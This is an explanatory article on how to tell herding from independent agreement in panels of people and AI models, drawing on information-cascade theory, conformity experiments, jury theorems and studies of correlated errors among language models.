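# Herding versus independent convergence in groups of AI systems and humans

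## What it means for a group to agree independently

When the members of a group give the same answer, they may have copied one another, or each may have reached the answer alone. Agreement that comes from copying is *herding*. Agreement that would have occurred even if nobody had known anyone else's answer is *independent convergence*. Economists have studied the difference in financial markets, philosophers and political scientists in juries and electorates, and computer scientists now study it in groups of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The difference matters whenever people treat agreement as evidence. Nine separate checks of a result are much stronger evidence than one check and eight copies of it, even though both produce nine identical answers.

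Suppose a conference sends a paper to nine reviewers, who may be people, AI models or a mix of both, and all nine recommend acceptance. Mixed panels already exist. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of papers at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Detection software had labelled 21% of the reviews as AI-generated, and 8,015 papers had at least one review of each kind.

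### Four explanations for nine approvals

The nine reviewers may have separate evidence that points the same way. For example, one may have rerun the code, another may have worked through the proofs, and a third may know the earlier literature well enough to see that the result is new. A unanimous verdict is most informative when it is reached this way, and authors would like to believe that every unanimous verdict is.

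Reviewers who agree may instead have drawn on a single source. Human reviewers may all have read the same glowing commentary, or learned from the same textbook to trust a method with a hidden flaw. For AI reviewers, the shared source is often training. Developers fit different models to overlapping collections of text, and nine copies of one model share all their training. Baumann and colleagues ran their own AI reviewers, built on GPT-5.1 and Claude, on 60 of the ICLR papers. AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The wording of the reviews is evidence against another possible explanation for these correlations, that AI reviewers pick up on quality that people miss. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's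 actual reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

A third possibility is selection. An editor who invites nine known admirers of a method will probably get nine approvals, because the reviewers favored the method before they read the paper. Friendship and professional networks can have a similar effect, because similar people tend to form ties (sociologists call this *homophily*). Selection can also happen after the invitations go out, when only some reviewers join the discussion. At ICML 2020, another machine-learning conference, the reviewers who joined the discussion of a paper had given it slightly lower initial scores than the whole set of reviewers had, according to Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*.

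Finally, reviewers may agree because they copy each other. A reviewer who was going to reject the paper reads two approvals and approves it instead. Perhaps she thinks the others know something she doesn't, or she doesn't want to stand out. If later reviewers do the same and stop using their own reading of the paper, the result is an *information cascade*.

### Herding and "spurious" herding

Economists define herding by what a person would otherwise have done. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) defines an investor as herding when knowing other investors' choices reverses her own. For example, she planned to buy but doesn't because others didn't, or she planned not to buy but does because others did. By this test, a reviewer who sees eight approvals and then approves is herding if she had meant to reject, but not if she would have approved anyway. An onlooker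 would record the same events in both cases.

The definition for one person also applies to a group. A group's agreement is herding if social influence produced it, so that at least some members would have answered differently if they had not known what others chose. *Social influence* here means any change in one member's answer that comes from learning another's answer or action.

Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "intentional" herding and contrast it with "spurious" herding, in which people with similar problems and similar information make similar choices. In their example, a sudden rise in interest rates makes shares less attractive, and many investors sell at once. This looks like herding, but each investor is reacting to the rate and would have sold without knowing that others were selling. Shared constraints can have the same effect. If foreign investors can trade in markets that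 are closed to domestic investors, bad news abroad may lead the foreigners to buy local shares from the locals. The data would then appear to show one herd buying and another selling, even though no investor had followed another.

*Common-cause agreement* is a wider term for independent convergence that comes from something the members share rather than from separate evidence. It includes both the nine reviewers with the same training and the nine an editor picked for their shared leaning. Bikhchandani and Sharma regard spurious herding as efficient because their investors are all responding sensibly to real news. That is fair for interest rates, but it does not extend to a flawed textbook or a gap in training data, which can lead nine reviewers to the same mistake without any communication between them.

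They also doubted that anyone could separate the two kinds of herding in market data, and wrote that doing so "may even be impossible". Many factors affect an investment decision at once, so a researcher who wants to subtract the reactions to public news has to decide which news was relevant and then measure it. Trading records show purchases and prices, but not what an investor expected or what she would have done had she known less. They thought that controlling carefully for earnings, interest rates and similar factors might remove part of the spurious component, but would leave the motives behind the rest unclear. The problem lasted, and Liberty Street Economics' *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes an empirical literature that had looked for clusters of similar trades and simply interpreted them as herding.

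Peer review is a little easier to study, because reviewers often file a first verdict before they can see anyone else's. These verdicts provide a *no-contact baseline*, a record of what each reviewer would have answered alone. At ICML 2020, the scores for a paper initially had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points on a six-point scale, which fell by about 0.2 after reviewers had seen one another's reviews and the authors' reply. But the reply was a common cause that could have brought the scores closer together even if no reviewer deferred to another. Stelmakh and colleagues tested one form of herding by randomising which reviewer was asked to open the discussion, and found no significant effect on whether the conference accepted the paper.

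### Two meanings of "independent"

Nine reviewers are causally independent if no reviewer's verdict affects another's. They are statistically independent if their errors are uncorrelated, so learning that one reviewer misjudged a paper does not change the odds that another did too. *Error correlation* is the tendency to be wrong on the same questions, with or without contact. Authors do not always say which sense of independence they mean. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered exam questions "independently", and specifies that the word means the copies did not communicate and is not a claim of statistical independence.

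Reviewers can be causally independent but far from statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a "tempting mistake" to infer that votes are uncorrelated because voters did not affect one another. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the votes can still be correlated because voters share evidence, concepts and methods, and sometimes a hot or noisy room.

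*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an experiment close to the nine-reviewer case. Nine AI models from seven model families separately judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the pairs. If their errors had been unrelated, all nine should have been wrong together on fewer than one of the 1,000 pairs, but they were wrong together on 51. Kohli estimates the panel's *effective number of votes*, the number of uncorrelated voters that would carry as much information, at about two. The human majority may be debatable on some of the 51 pairs, since Kohli deliberately included many that had divided the annotators. In that case, the models made fewer real errors than the figures suggest,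 but their judgments were still just as similar.

Less intuitively, members of a group can be in contact without making correlated errors. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, holds that a majority of independent voters, each more often right than wrong, grows more reliable as voters join. Estlund's *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994) argues that under certain conditions voters can become more accurate by deferring to opinion leaders without violating the theorem's independence assumption. *Independence Revisited*, a chapter of Goodin and Spiekermann's *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), likewise concludes that a lack of direct interaction is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for independence.

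Each of the nine reviewers could read a colleague's verdict and then, whatever it was, recheck the main proof alone. Some would change their minds. If the second reading is equally reliable whether the colleague was right or wrong, the reviewers' errors stay unrelated, and everyone may be more accurate than before. This condition is demanding, because a reviewer who leans even slightly towards the verdict she has just read violates it.

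### Independence once the truth is fixed

Statistical independence needs refining as a definition of independent agreement, because good reviewers' verdicts should correlate. Suppose half of all papers are sound, and every reviewer approves 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Before anyone reports, the chance that reviewer 2 approves a given paper is 50%. If reviewer 1 approves it, the paper is 80% likely to be sound, and the chance that reviewer 2 approves rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Their verdicts correlate because both depend on whether the paper is sound. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the same explanation for correlation between competent jurors' verdicts.

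What one wants is *conditional independence*. Hold the true answer fixed, for instance by looking only at sound papers, and ask whether one verdict still helps to predict another. In the example it does not, since reviewer 2 approves 80% of sound papers whatever reviewer 1 did. With *x* for the true answer:

P(both approve | *x*) = P(reviewer 1 approves | *x*) × P(reviewer 2 approves | *x*)

Common causes other than the truth can still make votes dependent. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who judge a defendant more kindly in sunny weather. Even among innocent defendants, one juror's vote of "innocent" is then evidence that the weather was sunny, which makes it more likely that another juror will also vote "innocent".

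An obvious common cause of reviewers' errors is the difficulty of the paper. If reviewers misjudge 10% of easy papers and 40% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, each reviewer errs on 25% of papers overall. That rate rises to 34% among papers that a given colleague misjudged, because most of those are hard. Among papers of equal difficulty, this correlation disappears. A fair test of a panel is therefore whether errors are independent given both the true answer and the difficulty of the question.

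Kohli ran such a test by grouping sentence pairs by how much human annotators disagreed about them, then shuffling each model's errors at random within each group. Shuffling preserves each model's error rate and the effect of difficulty, but removes anything else the models' errors have in common. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39 in the real data and 0.06 after shuffling. Difficulty, at least as measured by human disagreement, therefore explains little of the overlap. This measure would miss sentences that are hard for models but easy for people.

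How much to hold fixed is a matter of judgement. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that if no reviewer affects another and every common cause is held fixed, including the training, the commentary and the weather, then conditional independence follows from standard assumptions about causation. But one of those common causes may be misleading evidence. In their example, a team of doctors assesses whether a woman is pregnant from a test that has given a rare false negative. Given that result, the doctors' opinions could be perfectly independent and most of them would still be wrong, and a larger team would only make a wrong majority more likely. In their model, each problem is either easy (voters are usually right) or hard (voters are usually wrong). As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the share of easy problems, rather than certainty as in Condorcet's theorem.

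### Language models as members of a group

An *agent* here is a language model that takes inputs, which may include other agents' outputs, and produces answers or actions. The model is a large mathematical function that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Because a model usually picks its tokens with some randomness, two copies of it can answer the same question differently. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, but in practice the copies still differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to traffic on the server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. Servers process requests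 in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service, can change that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Hao and colleagues set their five copies of GPT-4o to temperature zero, and the copies still disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions. A split vote among copies is therefore not a sign that they bring different evidence or training to the question.

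An agent "sees" another's output when software inserts that output into the text the agent receives. Experimenters can therefore control what passes between agents far more tightly than they could with human reviewers, who may have heard about the paper elsewhere. Hao and colleagues gave agents only their peers' answers in one condition, and the answers with the reasoning behind them in another. In a control condition, they asked the agents to reconsider without any peer information. That control comes close to the counterfactual in Bikhchandani and Sharma's definition, although an agent may change its answer between runs for reasons unrelated to its peers.

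### Influence, error correlation and correctness

The nine approvals do not establish whether any reviewer's verdict changed because of another's, whether the reviewers tend to misjudge the same papers, or whether this paper is sound. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other two.

Stelmakh and colleagues recount a study from 2000, by Hofer and colleagues, in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion brought the two members of a pair closer together but showed no sign of making them more accurate. If it had been leading each pair to the right answer, different pairs would be expected to move closer to each other too, and they did not. Kohli's models had no contact with one another. They were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and right on 290 of those (90.9%), whereas independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have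 been right practically every time. Herding can still produce a correct answer. If eight reviewers copy a ninth who has checked everything properly, their verdict is exactly as reliable as that one check.

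## How copying makes a group agree

Economists' standard account of herding is the information cascade, which two papers worked out separately in 1992. In both, people decide one after another, and each person sees what the earlier ones chose but not why. People in these models want only to be right, not to fit in, and they copy because other people's choices contain information.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, all equally reliable, and 99 of the 100 tips favor B. The one person with a tip for A arrives first and goes in. The second person has a tip for B but can infer that the first had a tip for A. The two tips cancel, leaving A's slight advantage, so she goes to A as well. She would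 have gone there whichever tip she had, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons as she did, as does everyone after. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

### The model, one reviewer at a time

Banerjee's formal model is more complicated than his example because the options form a continuous line and some people have no tip. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a version simple enough to solve by hand. This version fits the nine reviewers if they announce their verdicts in a fixed order.

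Suppose the paper is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each reviewer reads it alone and forms a private impression, good or bad, which is correct with probability *p*, between ½ and 1. The impressions are independent given whether the paper is sound, so the panel starts with nine separate pieces of evidence. Each reviewer hears the earlier verdicts but not the impressions behind them, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

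Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply here with odds. The odds that the paper is sound start at 1 to 1. A good impression multiplies them by *p*/(1−*p*), and a bad one divides them by the same number. If *p* is 2/3, one good impression makes the odds 2 to 1, and a bad one then returns them to 1 to 1.

Reviewer 1 has only her own impression, so she follows it, and everyone can infer it from her verdict. If reviewer 2's impression matches hers, he gives the same verdict. If it conflicts, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin.

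Reviewer 3 may have heard one approval and one rejection. In that case the first two impressions must have been opposite, the evidence is balanced again, and she is in the position reviewer 1 was in. Suppose instead that she has heard two approvals. Reviewer 1's impression was certainly good. Reviewer 2's was probably good, though he may have had a bad one and approved on the toss of a coin. The chance of two approvals is therefore

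*p* × [*p* + ½(1−*p*)] = *p*(1+*p*)/2 if the paper is sound, and

(1−*p*) × [(1−*p*) + ½*p*] = (1−*p*)(2−*p*)/2 if it is unsound.

Now let reviewer 3's own impression be bad. Dividing the first chance by the second, and then dividing by *p*/(1−*p*) for her bad impression, gives the odds that the paper is sound:

(1+*p*)/(2−*p*)

This is more than 1 whenever *p* is more than ½, so she approves a paper she thought was bad. She would also have approved it if she had thought it was good, so her verdict no longer depends on her reading. Reviewer 4 therefore learns nothing from it, faces the same two informative approvals and approves too, as do all the later reviewers. Bikhchandani and Sharma's general rule is that a person is in a cascade exactly when one choice leads the other by two or more among those who went before.

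With *p* at 2/3, reviewer 3's odds that the paper is sound are only 5 to 4, so she approves it while believing there is a 44% chance that it is unsound. Later reviewers with good impressions would have approved the paper on their own, so only those with bad impressions herd in the counterfactual sense, approving a paper they would otherwise have rejected.

### How often a cascade is wrong

Suppose the paper is in fact sound. The first two reviewers both approve with probability *p*(1+*p*)/2, both reject with probability (1−*p*)(2−*p*)/2, and split with probability *p*(1−*p*). A split returns the panel to where it began, so it delays the cascade without changing which way it is likely to go. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore the chance of two rejections divided by the chance of either kind of agreement:

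(1−*p*)(2−*p*) / [(1−*p*)(2−*p*) + *p*(1+*p*)]

With *p* at 0.55, the chance of a wrong cascade is (0.45 × 1.45) / (0.45 × 1.45 + 0.55 × 1.55), or 0.434. One reviewer working alone would be wrong with probability 0.45, so watching the others lowers the error rate by less than two percentage points. Adding reviewers to the sequence does not help. If 1,001 people with the same 55% accuracy voted separately, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand votes, but if they voted in sequence, they would end in a wrong cascade 43% of the time. More accurate readings help both kinds of panel, and at *p* = 0.75 the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 19%.

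Cascades also start early. The chance of a split, *p*(1−*p*), is never more than ¼, so the chance of two in a row is at most 1/16. The probability that a cascade has begun is therefore at least 15/16, or about 0.94, after four reviewers and above 0.996 after eight. On a panel of nine, the last five verdicts will usually add no information.

Small differences in accuracy between early deciders can change when a cascade begins. If the first reviewer is slightly more accurate than the others, the second should defer to her even when his impression conflicts with hers, so the cascade begins one step sooner. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that everyone from the third person on is better off if the first is slightly less accurate than the rest, because the second then relies on his own impression and reveals it. They suggest that a group might do best to hear its least accurate members first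 and its most accurate last, although they doubt that this order would arise by itself. Banerjee proposes stopping the first few people from seeing one another's choices. People who did not yet know their place in the line might all agree to this, since each person who ignores her own information harms everyone behind her.

The model depends on two conditions that often fail. The first is that people see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them. If reviewers could read one another's notes, everyone could use every impression, and a long enough run of bad ones would reverse a mistaken streak of approvals. The second is that following costs the same for everyone. In a stock market, buyers push the price up, and Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a 1998 model by Avery and Zemsky in which the price reflects all the information in earlier trades. Each investor then does best to act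 on her own signal, and no cascade starts. Herding returns in their model if traders are also unsure how well informed the others are, because they may mistake imitators for experts.

### What a cascade leaves behind

The outcome of a cascade depends on the order in which people decide. Suppose two of four reviewers have good impressions and two have bad ones. If the two with good impressions speak first, all four approve, and if the other two speak first, all four reject. Reviewers who answered separately would split two against two in any order. Rerunning the group in a different order, where possible, therefore tests for influence.

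Outcomes should also vary from one run to the next. Banerjee expected choices to be "very volatile across several plays of the same game", because a few partly random tips decide where the first crowd forms. If many large panels judged the same sound paper at *p* = 0.55, each would be nearly unanimous, but about 57% of the panels would approve it and 43% would reject it. If the panelists never heard one another, each panel would split roughly 55 to 45, and nearly all panels would lean the same way. If the groups were alike at the start, near-unanimity within them and disagreement between them are hard to explain without influence. Researchers have looked for this pattern by running parallel copies of a group, in the Music Lab experiments on song downloads and, with language models, in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026).

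Third, a cascade is fragile because, however long it gets, it contains the information of only the few people who started it. Suppose that after eight approvals an outsider publishes a replication that casts doubt on the paper, and that this evidence is slightly weaker than one reviewer's reading. If the ninth reviewer's own impression is bad, she has two pieces of evidence against the paper. The first two approvals, one of which may have come from a coin toss, do not outweigh them, and the next six add no information, so she rejects the paper. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional public evidence would help a line of 1,000 people with *p* at 0.75. The chance that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade is 0.81 with no public evidence, 0.86 with an average of one release along the line, and 0.98 with an average of ten.

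Fragility is less useful as a test outside the model, because the members of a group can also change their minds all at once for independent reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible cascade among 84 growers in a New Mexico village. None of them planted a new hybrid corn in 1945, but it yielded three times as much as the old seed, and by 1947 60% had adopted it. Two years later only 3% still grew it, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. Some growers may well have copied their neighbors, both in adopting the corn and in dropping it. But every household could taste the corn for itself, and a bad taste would have caused the same collapse even if nobody had paid attention to their neighbors.

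The most direct sign of a cascade is that people's choices stop reflecting their private information. Reviewers with bad impressions approve as often as reviewers with good ones. To check this, an observer needs to know what each person privately believed, which is rarely recorded.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, solved this problem by supplying the private information themselves. They used two urns with three balls each. Urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held the reverse. One urn was chosen at random, and six participants took turns drawing a ball from it in private, putting it back, and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Participants earned money for a correct answer. Each draw indicated the correct urn with probability *p* = 2/3. Each participant heard the earlier announcements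 but did not see the earlier draws.

In 56 rounds with these urns, the early announcements leaned far enough to one side to support a cascade. One formed in 41 of those rounds (73%), sometimes on the wrong urn. The evidence for influence is unusually good because the experimenters had a record of every draw. When a participant drew *b* but announced A after hearing others announce A, the experimenters could see that she had gone against her own evidence. They could also rule out the usual common causes of agreement, since participants had no prior opinions about which urn the experimenter would pick.

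About a quarter of the possible cascades failed to form, and later work put more emphasis on this reluctance to follow others. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this type and used participants' actual behavior to estimate when following others would earn them more. Actual behavior matters here because real predecessors make mistakes, unlike the perfectly rational ones in the model. When participants would have done better to go against their own signal, most failed to do so. The average participant abandoned her signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, whereas someone maximizing her earnings would have switched at anything above 1 to 1.

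A later correction reduced the estimated size of this effect. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the sample of draws, although participants had been told the true figure. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, used the true accuracies and a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions. In their analysis, people followed others 60% of the time when that was the better choice, up from Weizsäcker's 44%, and kept to their own signal 92% of the time when that was better. On average, participants began to go against their signals once that had a 61% chance of being right, down from Weizsäcker's 68%. They still followed too little, but their losses were modest. They earned 87% of what the best choices would have brought them in the situations where following was better. In a separate experiment with nearly 20,000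 decisions, the same researchers found almost no bias towards one's own signal.

Any such reluctance means that real streaks carry more information than the model's. In the model, reviewer 3's odds of (1+*p*)/(2−*p*) stay below 2 to 1 however accurate the readings are, so a person with Weizsäcker's threshold would never follow the earlier reviewers. At the corrected threshold of about 1.6 to 1, she would follow them only if readings were at least 83% accurate. Otherwise she would reject the paper she thought was bad, and reviewer 4 would learn something from her decision. A long run of approvals from people like her therefore reflects more than two people's evidence, and breaking it should take more than one weak contrary report. An observer who identifies herding by its fragility could miss herds of real people. Language models may have different thresholds again. *Disentangling the Drivers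 of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) adapts the task to them, using a patient's symptom as the private signal and the decisions of one to three advisers in place of earlier announcements.

### Going along with the group

People also copy for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes experiments in which groups of seven to nine male students looked at a standard line and said aloud which of three others had the same length. All but one student in each group were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The real subject answered last or nearly last. People who did the task alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer on 36.8% of the misleading trials. About a quarter of them never went along with the majority, while some did nearly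 every time.

Subjects erred on 3.6% of trials when they faced one opponent, 13.6% with two, and 31.8% with three, but larger majorities added little. When another person in the row gave the correct answers, subjects yielded only a quarter as often as they did to a unanimous majority.

Social pressure alone does not explain these results, even though anyone could see the right answer. A subject who trusted the others' eyesight as much as his own had grounds for doubting himself. If he and the first two speakers were each right 99% of the time, the odds under the cascade model would be nearly 2 to 1 in favor of their answer over his. Asch found both kinds of reason when he interviewed those who yielded. Some had concluded that the majority was right, and others said they had not wanted to spoil the results.

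Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named the two kinds of influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). *Informational influence* is accepting what others say as evidence about the world. *Normative influence* is conforming to what others expect. An information cascade involves only informational influence. To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's task with some subjects behind partitions, who answered by pressing a button and believed their answers were anonymous. These subjects had as much information about the others' answers as in Asch's room, but much less reason to fear disapproval. They made fewer errors, which points to normative influence, but they still made some. Subjects who wrote down their own answer before learning the others' yielded much less. Subjects in groups offered a prize for making few errors followed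 the wrong majority more often, presumably because they felt an obligation to the group.

Deutsch and Gerard also found that subjects yielded more when they judged the lines from memory. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people rely more on others when they are less sure of their own judgment, as the cascade model implies. A wish to fit in could also contribute to that result, because it is easier to give way when one has doubts.

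Like a cascade, normative conformity stops choices from reflecting private beliefs and can let the first speaker determine what the group says. Different groups given the same question may therefore settle on different answers, at least on matters of taste or real uncertainty. In Asch's line-judging task, groups without his actors would hardly ever differ, because the first speaker would have nobody to conform to and would nearly always be right.

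Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that agreement held together by sanctions or a taste for conformity becomes more robust as people join, whereas a cascade stays just as fragile. Asch's experiments complicate this contrast, because a single dissenter was enough to weaken a unanimous group's influence. Even when the dissenter chose a line further from the right length than the majority's, subjects' errors fell to 9%. He had given them no evidence for the correct answer, but he may have shown them that people in the room could be wrong. A cleaner test would let members see the others' answers but keep their own secret. A cascade should then continue as before, while agreement that rests on approval should weaken.

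### Copying to protect a reputation

A fund manager may imitate other managers to protect her reputation with her employer. *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a 1990 paper by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, models two managers who decide in turn whether to make the same investment. Each may be able or not, and neither the managers nor their employers know which. As Bikhchandani and Sharma explain, the model assumes that two able managers would receive the same signal about the investment, while managers without ability receive unrelated noise. Agreement is therefore a sign of ability, even when both managers are wrong, because two able managers could have received the same misleading signal. A manager who fails alone looks incompetent, so the second manager does best to copy the first, whatever her own signal was. Any later managers also copy the first.

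From outside, this looks very much like a cascade. The first signal decides the result, so order matters and repeated runs would differ. Later managers' choices do not reflect what they know, and Bikhchandani and Sharma describe this herd as fragile too, because it rests on so little information. But the motive is different, since Banerjee's diners get the full benefit of choosing the better restaurant, while Scharfstein and Stein's managers are rewarded for persuading someone else that they are right. If an employer could not see who had chosen what, or paid only for returns and ignored apparent ability, managers would no longer have this reason to herd, but any cascade would remain.

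The second person's decision also helps distinguish a cascade from herding to protect a reputation. When the first two people in the basic cascade model have conflicting signals of equal quality, the second follows the first only half the time, whereas a manager protecting her reputation always follows. This test requires knowing the second person's signal. An experimenter can arrange that, but researchers who work from trading records have to estimate herding without it.

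## Agreement without contact and the number of independent votes

Cascades, social pressure and worries about reputation all depend on people knowing what others chose. The nine AI models in Kohli's panel were not shown one another's answers, yet on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, all nine were wrong. Separate models can share mistakes because they were trained on overlapping text, because developers refined them in similar ways, because some were trained on other models' outputs, or because a question misleads nearly everyone.

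### Where shared mistakes come from

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and different companies collect much of the same text from the public web. If thousands of pages repeat a false claim, every model trained on those pages learns that the claim is likely to appear in text. In post-training, developers then train the model further on example answers and ratings of its replies. Companies that reward the same kind of answer train their models toward similar answers.

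Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, either deliberately, to pass a strong model's abilities on to a cheaper one, or by accident, because the web now contains so much AI-generated text. This makes copying harder to distinguish from a common cause. If model B's training text included model A's answer to the question both now face, their agreement is close to herding. If B only picked up A's general habits, the agreement has a common cause. The models exchange no messages during the test in either case, so a record of their messages would not distinguish the two.

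Finally, the question itself may be the common cause. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 exam questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among each question's nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100%. On questions about Colombian law, models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A tempting wrong option might well mislead people too, so this kind of agreement need not come from how developers train models.

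### How often models make the same mistake

Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They used records from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice exams. On Helm, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. On the leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, usually with nine wrong options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

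Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If one of three wrong options attracts 60% of the wrong answers and the others 20% each, two models with nothing else in common will match 44% of the time when both are wrong. One option would have to attract about three-quarters of the wrong answers on a typical question to produce Helm's 60% this way. The Colombian results make that more plausible than it sounds, so the averages alone don't show that shared training is responsible.

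Differences between pairs are more informative, because every pair faced the same tempting options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, after Kim and colleagues controlled for other features, two models matched 7.6 percentage points more often if they shared an architecture and 6.6 points more often if they came from the same company. On Helm, two models matched about 13.5 points more often when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2.2 points more often when they came from the same company. Two strong models from different companies may therefore share more of their mistakes than two weak ones from the same company. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, since two good models that both answer a mislabeled question correctly will appear to share a mistake.

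Some pairs of models matched so closely that they probably had an undisclosed connection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

Shared errors also matter where nobody takes a vote. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere may have been a poor fit for the job, in which case rejecting them was not an error.

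A match on wrong answers ignores how confident each model was. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that uses confidence as well, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It starts from the probability that each model gives to each option. Observed agreement, *c*_obs, is the chance that the two models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For one question, this is the sum over all options of

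(model 1's probability for the option) × (model 2's probability for the option)

and *c*_obs is the average over questions. Expected agreement, *c*_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂, and every question has *m* options, then

*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1−*a*₁)(1−*a*₂)/(*m*−1)

CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

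Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on ten-option questions. Their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/9, or 0.50. If their observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.5, halfway between chance agreement and complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models. They compared each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers, which reduced the risk of pairing a model with its own descendant. More accurate models had more similar errors. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models post-trained to follow instructions, as one would expect if post-training makes models more alike. However, CAPA has the same weakness as the random-choice baseline, because its formula for unrelated models spreads their wrong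 answers evenly over the options.

In another experiment, nine models marked other models' written answers without seeing the official solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after adjustment for those models' actual accuracy. A judge with the same gap in its knowledge as the writer cannot notice the resulting mistake, so its approval adds little evidence that the answer is correct.

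### When there is no right answer

Open-ended requests have no errors to compare, so researchers compare the replies themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 requests based on real chatbot conversations to more than 70 models, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They collected 50 replies from each model to each request and converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average similarity between embeddings of different models' replies to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family wrote an identical nine-word motto for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues suggested shared data or training on AI-generated text as possible causes, but could not test either because companies keep their training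 details private.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected to judging a similarity of 0.8 against random pairs of replies from the whole collection, which mostly had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Replies to different requests have different topics and vocabulary, so any two relevant replies to the same request will look alike by comparison. A better baseline is a pair of replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. In Jiang and colleagues' own data, such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs of replies to the same request, whatever ideas they expressed, exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. This still indicates some convergence, but much less than the comparison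 with random pairs suggested.

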